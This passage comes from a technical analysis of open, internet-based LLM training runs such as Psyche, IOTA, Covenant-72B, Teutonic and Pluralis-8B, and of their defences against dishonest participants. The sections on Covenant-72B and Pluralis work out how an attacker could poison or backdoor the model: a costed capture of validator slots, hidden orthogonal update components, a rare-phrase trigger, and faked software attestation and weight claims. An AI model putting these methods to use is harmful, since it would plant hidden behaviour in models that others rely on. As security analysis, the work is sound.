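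Any such test needs a cut-off. Suppose a run relied on the Jaccard index alone and accepted anything above 0.75. An attacker who could predict the other node's list could replace 14 of the 100 components with its own choices and still pass every time. Such a prediction is plausible because the two models are nearly the same. A stricter cut-off would leave attackers less room but would start to reject honest nodes. Nous Research acknowledged this trade-off and wrote that experiments were needed to determine how far an attacker could steer a run within the limits. It called practical verification "still an open problem".

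Psyche let nodes save bandwidth by sending only the sign of each component, without its size. This would also have limited the damage from a malicious participant, who couldn't send the enormous numbers that wreck a plain average. A coordinated group could still push many components the wrong way. Nous Research presented the feature only as compression, and gave no figures for the share of attackers Psyche could tolerate or the extra computation that duplicated work would require.

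Nous Research probably used the whitelist because it could not verify strangers' work, though neither of the two announcements says so outright. The company screened providers to create a trusted environment, and it had no working way to check anyone else. It also had a size requirement that security does not explain. In a thread on the company's forum, *Doing a new 5090 build*, someone with a consumer graphics card learned that the run was taking on groups with 64 H100s and would accommodate smaller contributions later. The company probably set this requirement because a few large contributors were easier to manage. Memory can't have been the reason, because the model was small enough to train on a single server with eight H100s.

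Consilience never opened to strangers. Nous Research ended the run after about 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the target. *The Next Phase of Psyche* explains the decision as a move "from provability to performance": the run had shown that training over the internet worked at this size, and the company now wanted better models. The post does not mention attacks, verification or the whitelist. Consilience was weak at that point. Lidin and colleagues measured its MMLU score at 24.2%, where guessing scores 25%, and INTELLECT-1's at 32.7% under the same conditions.

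Nous Research then used the network for its own development work. The last Consilience files on the Psyche Foundation model page date from August 2025. After them comes a series of small models used to compare mixtures of training data. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a later model that the company trained twice, once on 24 Psyche nodes and once conventionally, to test whether the network was good enough for production. In 2026, Lidin and colleagues still listed Consilience as whitelisted.

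### How IOTA was supposed to catch cheats

Macrocosmos works on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants, called miners, in its own currency. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, describe an earlier Bittensor contest in which strangers each trained a complete model of up to 14 billion parameters, and the best model won the whole reward. Dishonest miners posed little threat, because a bad model would lose without damaging anyone else's. But every miner needed enough hardware to train a whole model, and the prize encouraged miners to keep their models to themselves.

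With IOTA, Macrocosmos tried to get these competitors to collaborate. IOTA splits one model into a pipeline, so a miner can take part with a single graphics card. More people can afford to join than in a data-parallel run, but the pipeline is harder to defend because its miners depend much more on one another. A false result from one miner goes straight into the next miner's calculation, whereas in a data-parallel run it stays in a separate update that others can examine and discard.

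Anyone could register as a miner in IOTA, but it was only partly permissionless because every participant had to trust a central program called the orchestrator. The orchestrator assigned the layers and started each phase, and all the data participants exchanged went into a shared database. Quinque and colleagues chose a central hub over a peer-to-peer network because it made misconduct easier to spot.

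Validators followed one randomly chosen miner at a time, repeated part of its work and compared the results. Miners did not know when a validator was watching. Validators used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction and tolerates small rounding differences. It does not measure how large the numbers are, so validators would need another test to catch a miner that multiplied all its results by 1,000, which would still score a perfect match.

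IOTA checked averaging separately, using a method called butterfly all-reduce. It cuts a layer's parameters into one piece for each pair of miners working on that layer, and both miners in a pair average their piece independently. Three miners form three pairs, so there are three pieces and each miner averages two of them. If the two versions of a piece differ, at least one miner made a mistake or lied. A miner that always lies disagrees with every honest partner, which soon makes it easy to identify.

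Fifty miners form 1,225 pairs, and each pair averages one piece. If ten miners lie, 780 pieces go to two honest miners, 400 come back in two conflicting versions, and 45 go to two liars. If both liars send the same false result, the check misses it. Quinque and colleagues tried to prevent such collusion by telling miners only which pieces to average, not who else was averaging them. That does not help if one person owns both accounts and can compare their lists. The check also covers only the averaging, so miners who average correctly can still supply false parameters of their own.

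Quinque and colleagues report that the system tolerates failure rates of up to 35%, but this figure applies to machines that stop responding. A piece survives if either of its two miners is still running, so with 35% of miners gone, the system loses only about 12% of the pieces. If 35% of miners returned false results instead, about 46% of pieces would come back in two conflicting versions, and the system would have to determine which was correct.

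Quinque and colleagues also designed CLASP, a method for finding miners that damage the model. The orchestrator sends each sample of text along a random path through the pipeline and records the model's prediction error. It then flags miners that keep appearing on paths with high error. The method assumes that miners in different layers do not work together, which someone with several accounts could easily violate. They tested it in a simple simulation with 25 miners, assuming that each attacker raised the model's error by 10%. They left CLASP out of the first release, so IOTA opened with random rechecks and duplicated averaging. They described their results as preliminary until confirmed in real use.

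### The open run of June 2025

Macrocosmos launched IOTA in early June 2025, with plans for a 15-billion-parameter model in five stages. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the system "fell over almost immediately" from overload and adversarial attacks.

Cruz, who helped design IOTA, does not describe the attacks, count the attackers or say how much of the damage they did. We therefore can't tell from the collapse what fraction of attackers IOTA could tolerate, or whether its checks let false work through or could not keep up. The attackers' motives are also unknown. Bittensor pays its miners, so some may have wanted money for work they had not done, without wanting to ruin the model.

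Even so, this is the most direct evidence from the three projects, because attackers turned up almost as soon as the run opened. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience could not have shown whether this would happen, since they did not let strangers' machines in. Macrocosmos also had good reasons to stay open, as it was working on a network built around open participation and had just published a design meant to cope with hostile miners.

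In July, the team cut the model to 1.5 billion parameters in three stages. Cruz says this was to make experiments faster, because the full system had been overwhelmingly complex, and calls the decision unpopular but the most important of the project. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the team ran more than 700 experiments on the small model, using almost 15 trillion tokens in total, rewrote the software and raised its throughput roughly tenfold. Cruz says that Bittensor's adversarial setting helped to harden the system, but describes no new defence. Although the attacks helped to end the open run, the team spent most of its later work on making training faster and more reliable.

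### Orion-100B trained fast, but not for long

In 2026, Macrocosmos returned to large models with Orion-100B, this time without outside contributors. It rented 48 A100 processors from several providers and used them to hold three copies of the model, each split into 16 stages with one processor per stage. Cruz calls the infrastructure globally distributed, although all the processors were in five US data centres.

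The team's compression method cut each transfer between stages from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes, which reduced the transfer time at the median upload speed from about 1.3 seconds to 0.02. While training, the system processed about 9,000 tokens per second, roughly 65% of what Cruz expects from the same processors in one place with fast connections. After about 100 minutes of training, the machines paused for 22 minutes to synchronise, so they spent 82% of the time training.

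Strangers did contribute to one part of the system, the method for routing data between stages, which Bittensor miners had helped develop in a competition. Macrocosmos could test that method before using it, which is much easier than checking strangers' updates during a run.

The run lasted about two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens before the company stopped it to save money. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives these rough totals:

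| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

Orion-100B has the most parameters of the three models, but its training used only about one-ninetieth as much computation as INTELLECT-1's. At 9,000 tokens per second, training on 1 trillion tokens would take more than three years, unless Macrocosmos added more processors. Cruz presents the run as a test of whether the system works at this size, and reports stable learning but no benchmark scores. The run is good evidence that training a model this large over the internet can proceed at a useful speed. It did not produce a capable model, and it was far too short to show that a longer run would.

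Cruz calculates that the processors for one copy of the Orion-100B model cost as little as $20 an hour, compared with about $50 for a participant in the run that Lidin and colleagues describe. These are prices for taking part, not for equal amounts of computing, because the B200 processors in the second run are much newer and faster. Orion-100B's reported speed and price also leave out the cost of security, since Macrocosmos controlled every machine and had no strangers to check. If validators had to repeat some of the work, as in IOTA's original design, the cost would rise. A company training in its own data centre would not have that expense.

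Cruz writes that the team chose this set-up to balance cost with reliability, and does not mention security as a reason for excluding strangers. Given what happened in June 2025, security very probably played a part too. Macrocosmos plans to lift the restrictions step by step, allowing mixed hardware first, then cheap machines that their owners can take back at short notice, then untrusted contributors, and finally consumer hardware. Orion-100B avoided all of these difficulties at once, so its success doesn't show which of them had mattered most.

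Macrocosmos still runs Train at Home, an open project on Bittensor that uses the same technology. It accepts strangers with mixed, unreliable and consumer-grade machines. Cruz says it is not training a 100-billion-parameter model because the system needs more work before it can do so with acceptable speed and results.

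## Covenant-72B, where anyone may submit and a validator chooses

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72 billion parameters that Covenant AI, a start-up first called Templar, trained over the internet on strangers' machines. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, the run began on 12 September 2025, and the finished model was out by March 2026. Unlike INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, the run had no whitelist. Anyone with a powerful enough machine could submit updates, and in each round a validator chose up to 20 of them with a scoring system called Gauntlet. The participants then averaged the chosen updates, so the model's safety depended mostly on the validator's choices.

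### Results close to those of a 2023 model

Lidin and colleagues trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the same rule of thumb as for the earlier runs. This is eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 and 1.7 times as many as Consilience. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round and the validator accepted 16.9.

At least 70 accounts contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a minimum number of participants, because an account can pass from one participant to another. But one person can hold several accounts, so there could have been fewer than 70 separate contributors.

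They compared the finished model with two models of similar size that other developers had trained in data centres:

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| PIQA | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
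| OpenBookQA | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and Llama 2 on two, and never trailed either by more than 5.4 points. Its lead on MMLU came from a short final training phase on 14.2 billion tokens of better data, about a quarter of which were instructions. Before that phase, it scored 62.5% on MMLU, below the other two models. Its scores on the other tests hardly changed.

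The comparison models are old. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and the paper describing K2 dates from January 2025. In the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, rates Covenant-72B as equal to Llama 2. He says users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

The three models also differ in their data and training recipes, so the scores can't isolate the effect of letting anyone participate. They do show that open participation did not ruin the model in any way that ordinary tests detect. That is an achievement, given that Macrocosmos's open run had collapsed almost immediately three months before this one started.

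### How participants exchanged updates

Each participant held a full copy of the model and trained it for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes. It then compressed its pseudo-gradient with SparseLoCo, a method that cuts the pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 numbers and keeps only the 64 largest in each. Each kept number takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the chunk, so a chunk shrinks 146-fold, from 131,072 bits (4,096 numbers of 32 bits) to 896. The whole pseudo-gradient shrinks from about 291 gigabytes to 2.

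The participant saves whatever it did not send, reduces it by 5%, and adds it to its next pseudo-gradient. Small changes that keep pointing the same way therefore add up until they are sent. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced SparseLoCo and reports that it reached lower loss (prediction error) than uncompressed DiLoCo on models of up to 2 billion parameters. In Covenant-72B, communication took about 70 seconds per round, so the processors were training 94.5% of the time.

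Participants shared updates through online storage instead of connecting to one another. Each put its update in its own storage at Cloudflare, a large internet company, and posted the key for reading it on the Bittensor blockchain. This gave every update a reliable time stamp and let anyone inspect it, but it also let cheaters copy other people's work.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gauntlet with an open run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Covenant-72B used Gauntlet with some changes. The formulas and settings below come from the 1.2-billion-parameter run unless stated otherwise.

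The validator begins with fast checks on many participants. An update must arrive in a short window at the end of the round and have the right format. Each participant also sends two numbers from every block of its model, so that the validator can see whether its copy is up to date. Every round moved each parameter by the same amount α, so the average gap between two copies, divided by α, shows roughly how many rounds one of them has missed:

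SyncScore = (1 / αN) · Σᵢ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(participant)|

N is how many numbers the participant sent. A score above three counts as a failure, and each failure cuts one part of the participant's rating by a quarter, so four in a row leave 32% of it. This test catches machines that have fallen behind. But anyone in the run can compute the correct model's numbers, so a dishonest participant could pass by sending them with a made-up update.

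Next comes a slower test of whether the update helps. The validator measures the model's loss L on a random sample of text, applies the participant's update Δ to its own copy, and measures again:

LossScore = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

An update that lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.498 scores 0.002, while an invented update that raises it from 2.500 to 2.503 scores −0.003. The factor β makes the trial step smaller than a real one because a single participant's update is noisier than an average of many.

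An update that someone copied would pass this test, so Gauntlet also checks who did the work. It assigns each participant its own data in each round, and the validator compares how much the update lowers the loss on that data and on other text. Training helps most on the text a model has just seen, so an honest participant should usually do better on its own share. A copier's update comes from someone else's data and should do no better on the copier's share than on anything else. The validator keeps a running average μ of the results, counting +1 when the assigned data wins and −1 when it loses:

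μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data)

The constant γ sets how slowly the average changes. An honest participant's μ should settle above zero, while a copier's should stay near zero. The same check makes it unprofitable to register twice and send the same update under both names.

The loss scores fluctuated from round to round, even for a participant whose behavior never changed, and the validator had time to test only five participants per round. It therefore treated each test as a match between those five and updated their ratings with OpenSkill, a system for ranking game players. A participant's final score was its OpenSkill rating multiplied by μ.

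Bittensor pays each participant according to the square of how far their final score is above the lowest in the run, which is meant to stop people from splitting their hardware across many accounts. If one strong participant scores 10 points above the lowest and ten weak ones each score 1 point above it, the strong one earns ten times as much as the ten weak ones together. But squaring affects only the payments, and every accepted update has the same weight when the updates are averaged. Someone who wants influence over the model therefore gains more from ten accounts that barely qualify than from a single excellent account.

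In the last step, the validator publishes the list of top participants, 15 in the 1.2-billion-parameter run and up to 20 for Covenant-72B. Everyone downloads and averages those participants' updates, then moves to the next round. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues also scaled the updates using their median norm (a norm is an update's overall size). With this scaling, if 19 updates have a norm of about 1 and a malicious participant sends one with a norm of 1,000, that update still makes up only about a twentieth of the average.

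This scaling limits the size of an update but not its direction. After selecting updates, Covenant-72B did not use a median or clipping like BTARD's to keep the result close to the majority. If half of the accepted updates pointed in a harmful direction, they would make up half of the average.

### No planned attacks, but some real ones

Neither paper tests Gauntlet against a deliberate attack. In the 1.2-billion paper, Lidin and colleagues simulated an honest participant that was three rounds behind and another that trained on twice as much data as usual. Gauntlet's ratings distinguished both from a normal participant. This is evidence that Gauntlet measures effort, but neither participant was trying to cheat. The researchers also write that scaling the updates greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine participants in practice, but they give no figures and don't state what fraction of attackers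 the system can tolerate.

They admit that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour and that a participant may send a harmful update before its rating falls. If Covenant AI kept testing five participants per round, about four in five updates entered the average without being individually tested, so a participant with a good rating could usually get a false update accepted. Scaling limits the damage from one such update, but a group could send several at once.

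People tried to cheat in the live network. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to Covenant AI's project from the time of the smaller model, describes participants who copied others' updates. Some worked hard until they had a good rating, then switched off their machines and continued to benefit from it. On Christmas Day, probably in 2024, someone discovered that sending very large numbers could disrupt the whole network. The developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem, then strengthened the defences.

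The Christmas attack used one of the simplest methods, the same one that ruins a plain average in the five-participant example. It worked because the developers had not yet limited the size of updates. They then fixed this, which is a reason to run an open network at small scale for a long time before attempting a large model. But the defence developed in response to attacks that people noticed, and they would not have noticed one that left the loss unchanged.

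Learn Bittensor also puts the fault tolerance of AI training at only 5% to 7.5%, compared with 49% for Bitcoin. Bad updates from two of Covenant-72B's 20 slots, or 10%, would exceed that. But the guide doesn't give the source of the figure and seems to count late or faulty updates as well as dishonest ones, so it's a weak basis for a security estimate.

For Covenant-72B, the main evidence of cheating is the number of rejected updates. The validator rejected an average of 7.5 per round. The cap of 20 can't be the only reason, because about three slots per round stayed empty. Lidin and colleagues mention failed checks, poor quality and suspected copying as reasons, but don't say how common each was. Some rejected participants may just have had slow connections.

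### What half of the average would cost

An attacker with ten of the 20 slots would control half of the average. The price of such an attack depends partly on the length of the run. In each round, a participant trained for 30 steps on 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 11.8 million tokens. At 16.9 accepted updates per round, 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5,500 rounds. Each round lasted 20 minutes plus 70 seconds of communication, so 5,500 rounds would take about 81 days. The last saved copy of the model is numbered 6,190, and that many rounds would take 91 days. Neither estimate includes interruptions.

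Cruz's mid-2026 estimate puts the cost per participant at about $50 an hour. At that rate, running ten machines for 81 days would cost 10 × $50 × 24 × 81 = $972,000.

| Slots held | Share of the average | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the whole run | 5% | $97,000 |
| 10 for the whole run | 50% | $972,000 |
| 10 for the last 90 rounds | 50% in those rounds | $16,000 |

The last row matters because an attacker could join late. The final phase, which used better data, took about 90 rounds, or 32 hours, and had a large effect on the model. There would also have been no later training to undo an attack made then. Such an attack would cost more than $16,000, since each account would first have to earn a good rating, but probably much less than $1 million.

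Besides renting the machines, the attacker has to keep ten accounts synchronized with the run, upload every update on time, and train each account on its own assigned data. Only about three slots were free in an average round, so it would also have to outrank and displace about seven honest participants. Whenever the validator tests one of its updates, that update has to lower the loss on random text.

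Crude sabotage would therefore be hard to sustain. Ten accounts could suddenly reverse their updates and cancel or even outweigh the honest half of the average, because their updates would all point the same way while the honest ones would point in somewhat different directions. But the loss would rise, the attackers' ratings would fall, and the operator could return to a saved copy of the model, with some hours of everyone's time wasted.

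A patient attacker would do nearly all of the honest work and hide something harmful in it. Suppose each of the attacker's updates has an honest part and a harmful part at right angles to each other. If the harmful part is 0.6 of the update's total length, the honest part is 0.8, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If ten of the 20 updates being averaged contain the same harmful part, the average contains a harmful part 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 times as long as a typical update. Nobody has published a test of whether Gauntlet would rank such updates in the top 20. If the harm were a behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase, the loss on ordinary text could show no sign of it.

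The attacker might also recover its costs. Bittensor pays anyone who passes the checks, and honest participants presumably joined because the payments covered their costs. An attacker doing almost the same work would earn almost the same reward. Because Gauntlet makes influence over the model depend on useful computing, it protects well against a person with a laptop and a thousand accounts, but much less against someone who can afford the machines and cares more about influencing the model than about profit.

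### Open to anyone with eight B200s

Lidin and colleagues argue that the run proved open participation can work at a scale where earlier projects had relied on whitelists. They have a good case, since strangers joined and left for months, the validator replaced those who dropped out, and the resulting model was far better than INTELLECT-1 or Consilience. Covenant AI told anyone interested that there was no approval process, but warned that they would need at least eight B200s or similar hardware to be competitive.

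Cruz, whose company promotes a cheaper alternative, objects that the run was permissionless only in theory, because "almost no one can join". The objection holds despite that commercial interest. At $50 an hour, taking part costs $1,200 a day, which a university department could have afforded for a week but most hobbyists could not.

A participant also needed a very fast connection, because it had to download about 16 updates of 2 gigabytes each in an average round. At 500 megabits per second, the limit that Lidin and colleagues give, this would take more than eight minutes, but they report about 70 seconds for all communication. Participants probably had faster connections or used several at once. *The Bittensor Schism*, an article on the Bittensor community news site TAO Daily, describes commodity graphics cards and ordinary home internet connections, which is hard to reconcile with these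 figures.

High prices keep out attackers as well as hobbyists, but lowering the price of a place would not by itself make the run easier to capture. If each participant needed a tenth of the hardware and the run had ten times as many places, supplying half of the average would still cost the same. The total amount of honest computing protects the run. At Cruz's price, the 16.9 accepted participants together cost about $1.6 million over 81 days, a small sum for a government or a large company.

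Covenant AI says it is working to reduce the hardware each participant needs. That would give the validator many more updates to test, and with only five tests per round, a larger share would enter the average unchecked. The developers would have to pay for more testing or accept weaker protection.

### Who held the trusted roles

Bittensor consists of many separate projects, called subnets, each with its own task and rewards. *Bittensor Protocol*, a 2025 study of who holds Bittensor's tokens and earns its rewards, calls Bittensor the largest decentralised AI project by market value. Covenant AI ran the training on Subnet 3.

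In principle, several validators share the scoring on a subnet. Each locks up tokens as a stake, and Bittensor combines their scores to decide what each participant earns. But in the 1.2-billion run, only the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of accepted participants and the saved copies of the model that newcomers needed. Lidin and colleagues chose this for simplicity and wrote that later versions could spread these jobs out.

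Covenant AI describes much the same arrangement for saved copies in the 72-billion-parameter run. It says the job goes to the largest validator "or the most trustworthy one", but doesn't name that validator. Its engineers repaired the validator when it ran out of memory, so the company either ran it or worked closely with whoever did. These failures sometimes put participants out of sync with the run, which shows how much everyone depended on one machine. A dishonest validator could have filled the list with its own accounts, and neither paper explains how participants could have overruled it.

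Covenant AI also directed the training. It chose the data, adjusted the learning rate (the size of each training step) when fewer participants joined than expected, and shortened the rounds when participants found ways to work faster. After the open run, it trained the chat version without outside participants. Participants could run their own code, but those who didn't follow the common rules fell out of sync with the others and lost their rewards.

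Participants owned their storage accounts, but storage depended on Cloudflare, which could have cut all of them off. Using Cloudflare was a reasonable choice for speed, and it spared participants from opening their own machines to strangers. Learn Bittensor listed the storage of the model and parts of the project's governance as still centralised in the earlier run.

According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, the subnet also destroyed half of its participants' rewards during the run. Afterwards its leaders raised the share to at least 95% and gave the rest to the winner of a contest to write faster training code. Rules for the whole Bittensor network affected pay too. Weiss (2025) reports in *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer, just halved* that the network halved its supply of new tokens on 15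 December 2025. That cut was part of the design from the start, but participants in a run have no say in it.

Anyone could contribute to Covenant-72B without approval, but one validator chose which updates to use, and Covenant AI set the terms. The run was therefore only partly permissionless, although its developers call it permissionless. It was still far more open than INTELLECT-1 or Consilience, because the validator judged updates regardless of who submitted them.

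### The break with Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports his accusations against Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor. Dare said that Steeves still controlled the network while claiming that he no longer ran it. Three people jointly approve Bittensor's upgrades, and Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controlled all three votes. Dare also accused Steeves of stopping the rewards to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away the company's power to moderate its own channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and selling tokens to pressure the company.

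Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said that he had no power to stop rewards, and that he had sold some of his tokens in the company's three subnets because they were not running, which changed the rewards as any sale would. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism. He did not answer the charge about the three-person group.

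Neither man is a neutral witness. TAO Daily reports that Dare sold about $10 million worth of subnet tokens within hours of the announcement. Steeves co-authored the 2025 Gauntlet paper and holds a large stake in the network that Dare was attacking. Their disagreement over motives may never be settled, but some facts are undisputed. Dare could leave and take the team with him. Steeves could lower a subnet's rewards by selling his tokens, even if he had no special mechanism for it, and he could restrict what the head of a subnet did in the subnet's channel.

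The dispute came after training had ended, so it did not harm Covenant-72B. If it had started halfway through, it would have put at risk both the rewards that kept strangers' machines running and the team that maintained the validator. Gauntlet would not have helped, because it protects the run only from the people who submit updates.

Steeves relaunched Subnet 3 as Teutonic within days. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, Dare still held the subnet's owner key at that point, so controlling the scoring evidently did not require it. Steeves said he had written the original Templar mechanism himself and now considered it too limited because it forced everyone to use the same hardware. OpenAgents' *OAPN #3* reports that some of the people who had worked on Templar moved to another project.

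### A successor without averaging

Teutonic replaced shared training with a contest. Anyone may download the current best model, improve it by any method on any hardware, and submit the result. The evaluator runs both models on the same text and replaces the current best only if the submitted model is better by a set margin, with strong statistical confidence. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* covers the main contest, which lasted from 2 June to 10 August 2026. Submitted models won 203 of 2,163 comparisons.

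The best model has 8.6 billion parameters, less than an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, but scored 75.3% on MMLU, eight points higher. Its average score across 11 tests was also higher. Dendrite Holdings does not name the training data or say whether anyone checked it for the test questions. This is a serious omission because contestants may train on whatever they like, and it means the scores are not good evidence that the contest is a better way to train than Gauntlet.

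Like the Bittensor contest that came before IOTA, this contest avoids Gauntlet's main problem, because a bad model loses. The evaluator also tests every submission instead of a few per round. But a winner supplies the entire model, while one participant in Covenant-72B supplied a twentieth of one round's change. If a winning model has a harmful behaviour that the evaluation text never triggers, everyone who continues from that model starts with the behaviour.

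The contest also brings back a drawback of the earlier one, because each challenger must be able to train the whole model alone. The work of the more than 1,900 losing challengers does not go into the result. Steeves has said he wants to reach 1 trillion parameters this way, but very few people could enter a contest at that size.

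## Pluralis-8B, open to volunteers with the operator in the trusted roles

Pluralis-8B is a language model with 8.6 billion parameters that volunteers helped to train on their own graphics cards, mostly consumer ones. Pluralis Research, Alexander Long's start-up, ran the training from 14 May to 23 June 2026 on a system called Agora. Agora splits the model into a pipeline, so a volunteer could take part with one card. Covenant-72B required about eight data-centre processors per participant because each participant held the whole model. But Pluralis kept the trusted roles in its own run. It decided which machines could join, ran the first and last layers, and did all the averaging.

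### Volunteers with one graphics card each

A volunteer needed a card with 24 gigabytes of memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Pluralis turned away data-centre cards, with one exception, to show that the system did not depend on them. Over the 40 days, 176 people or groups contributed 330 machines. At most 60 could take part at a time. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 got in, after a median wait of 5.8 hours. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

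Avraham and colleagues trained the model on 500 billion tokens of educational web text. This took 3.08 × 10²² operations, about half as many as INTELLECT-1. They judged the run by its loss, which ended at 2.41, rather than by benchmark scores. For comparison, they trained the same model with the same compression in a conventional cluster for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The loss was slightly lower in the cluster, so training on volunteers' machines did little visible harm.

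Volunteers probably supplied less than half of the computing power. Pluralis's machines in the first and last stages supplied 30% of the total, judging by the processors' rated speeds. If its 20 machines in the middle stages were of the same type, Pluralis supplied about 56% in all.

### Where the lost efficiency went

The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of rated computing power, this was 63% of the speed of a cluster of H100 processors training Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. Avraham and colleagues do not break down the 37% shortfall by cause, but their measurements suggest that communication and volunteers joining and leaving contributed to it.

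In the five middle stages, where the volunteers worked, processors were busy 42% to 50% of the time, compared with 81% to 87% in the first and last stages. A typical middle machine waited 139 milliseconds for each piece of work and computed for 276 milliseconds. Machines with the longest network delays did about 40% less work than those with the shortest, although they also tended to have weaker cards. Some of the idle time was deliberate, because Pluralis kept more machines in the middle stages than it needed so that departures would not hold up the pipeline.

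They attribute none of the loss to security measures, and they describe no machine that repeated or scored the volunteers' work. The 63% is therefore the efficiency of an open run without such checks. If half of the machines had only repeated the other half's work, the efficiency would have been about 32%.

### How Pluralis controlled the run

A central program called the Authorizer decided which machines could join. It checked that each one had suitable hardware, that other machines could reach it, that its owner had an account, and that it was running an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software. It then issued a short-lived credential, a signed digital document that ties the machine's identity to a cryptographic key.

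When two machines connected, each showed its credential and proved that it held the matching secret key. They could therefore recognise each other without contacting the Authorizer, and reject any machine it had not admitted. Pluralis could expel a machine by refusing to renew its credential.

The Authorizer also assigned each machine to a stage, and it assigned volunteers only to the middle stages. The first stage turns text into numbers, and the last measures the prediction error that the whole model learns from. Dolatabadi and colleagues, also at Pluralis, argue that the two stages need protection because of these roles. Avraham and colleagues give a more practical reason for keeping volunteers out of them, saying that these stages run on stable cloud machines with fast connections.

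Each middle stage had about 16 machines, four from Pluralis and 12 from volunteers, and each machine trained its own copy of the same layers. Every 20 steps, 5% of the parameters were averaged across the machines, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. Volunteers sent in their values, but only Pluralis's machines computed the averages. This was meant to stop a volunteer from spoiling a round by leaving halfway through. It also prevented volunteers from falsifying the averaging itself, which a dishonest node could have done in INTELLECT-1.

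A program called a trainer sent a piece of text to one machine in the pipeline's first stage, received the result, passed it to a machine in the second stage, and so on. Pluralis apparently ran all 745 trainers too, since volunteers could serve only in the middle stages.

Avraham and colleagues admit that the run was not decentralised, but hope to remove the need for central control. They also write that no single party ever has the complete model. This was true of the volunteers but not of Pluralis, which had machines in every stage and kept saved copies of their layers. The run was partly permissionless, and its operator held more of the trusted roles than Covenant-72B's did.

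### What a software check can prove

Avraham and colleagues say that the check for unmodified software protects the run from participants who might corrupt gradients or poison the model, but they do not explain how the check works. It can't prove much on a machine that Pluralis does not control, because the owner can change whatever the software reports about itself. A modified version could send the fingerprint of the genuine one. An owner could also join with the genuine software, then copy the credential and secret key into a different program. Other machines would accept that program, because the credential shows only who holds the key.

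Security hardware of the kind EXO Labs proposes would make this harder, but Avraham and colleagues do not mention any. The check is still useful against outdated software and clumsy tampering. Credentials also let Pluralis expel a cheat, if someone notices the cheating. Avraham and colleagues concede that the operator cannot directly check whether a volunteer's machine is doing its job once it has joined. An expelled volunteer might also return under another name, and Avraham and colleagues do not say how hard it was to open a new account.

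### What an admitted liar could do

A dishonest volunteer could return false results to the trainers, which would pass them on to the next stage. If one of the 16 machines in each of the five middle stages returned false results, a piece of text would have a (15/16)⁵, or 72%, chance of avoiding all five, so 5 of the 80 machines would affect 28% of the text. The real share could be higher, because trainers send more work to machines that respond quickly, and making up numbers is faster than computing them.

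A malicious participant could also send false parameters. Pluralis's machines took a plain weighted average of what they received, and Avraham and colleagues describe no median, clipping or other limit on the values. Machines in the same stage hold almost identical parameters, so an attacker would know roughly what the others were sending and could steer the average almost anywhere. Every machine in the stage, including Pluralis's own, then adopts the result.

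Participants could also abuse the weights. A machine gets more weight if its own software reports having processed more text. A machine that claimed 15 times as much text as each of the others would have half of the total weight. Avraham and colleagues describe no check on these claims.

Several of the run's safeguards also depended on the volunteer's own software. The software shut itself down if it missed two out of three averaging rounds. It kept a newcomer's parameters out of the average for the first 500 steps, or about seven hours. This waiting period resembles the probation that Gorbunov and colleagues proposed, but it was meant to let an outdated copy of the parameters catch up, and a dishonest volunteer could have removed it.

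Pluralis would probably have noticed crude sabotage. Its monitoring raised an alarm if the loss or the gradients grew out of control, and the system saved the model every 500 steps, so the team could have restored an earlier copy. Finding the culprit would have been harder, because most of the data about a volunteer's machine came from the machine itself.

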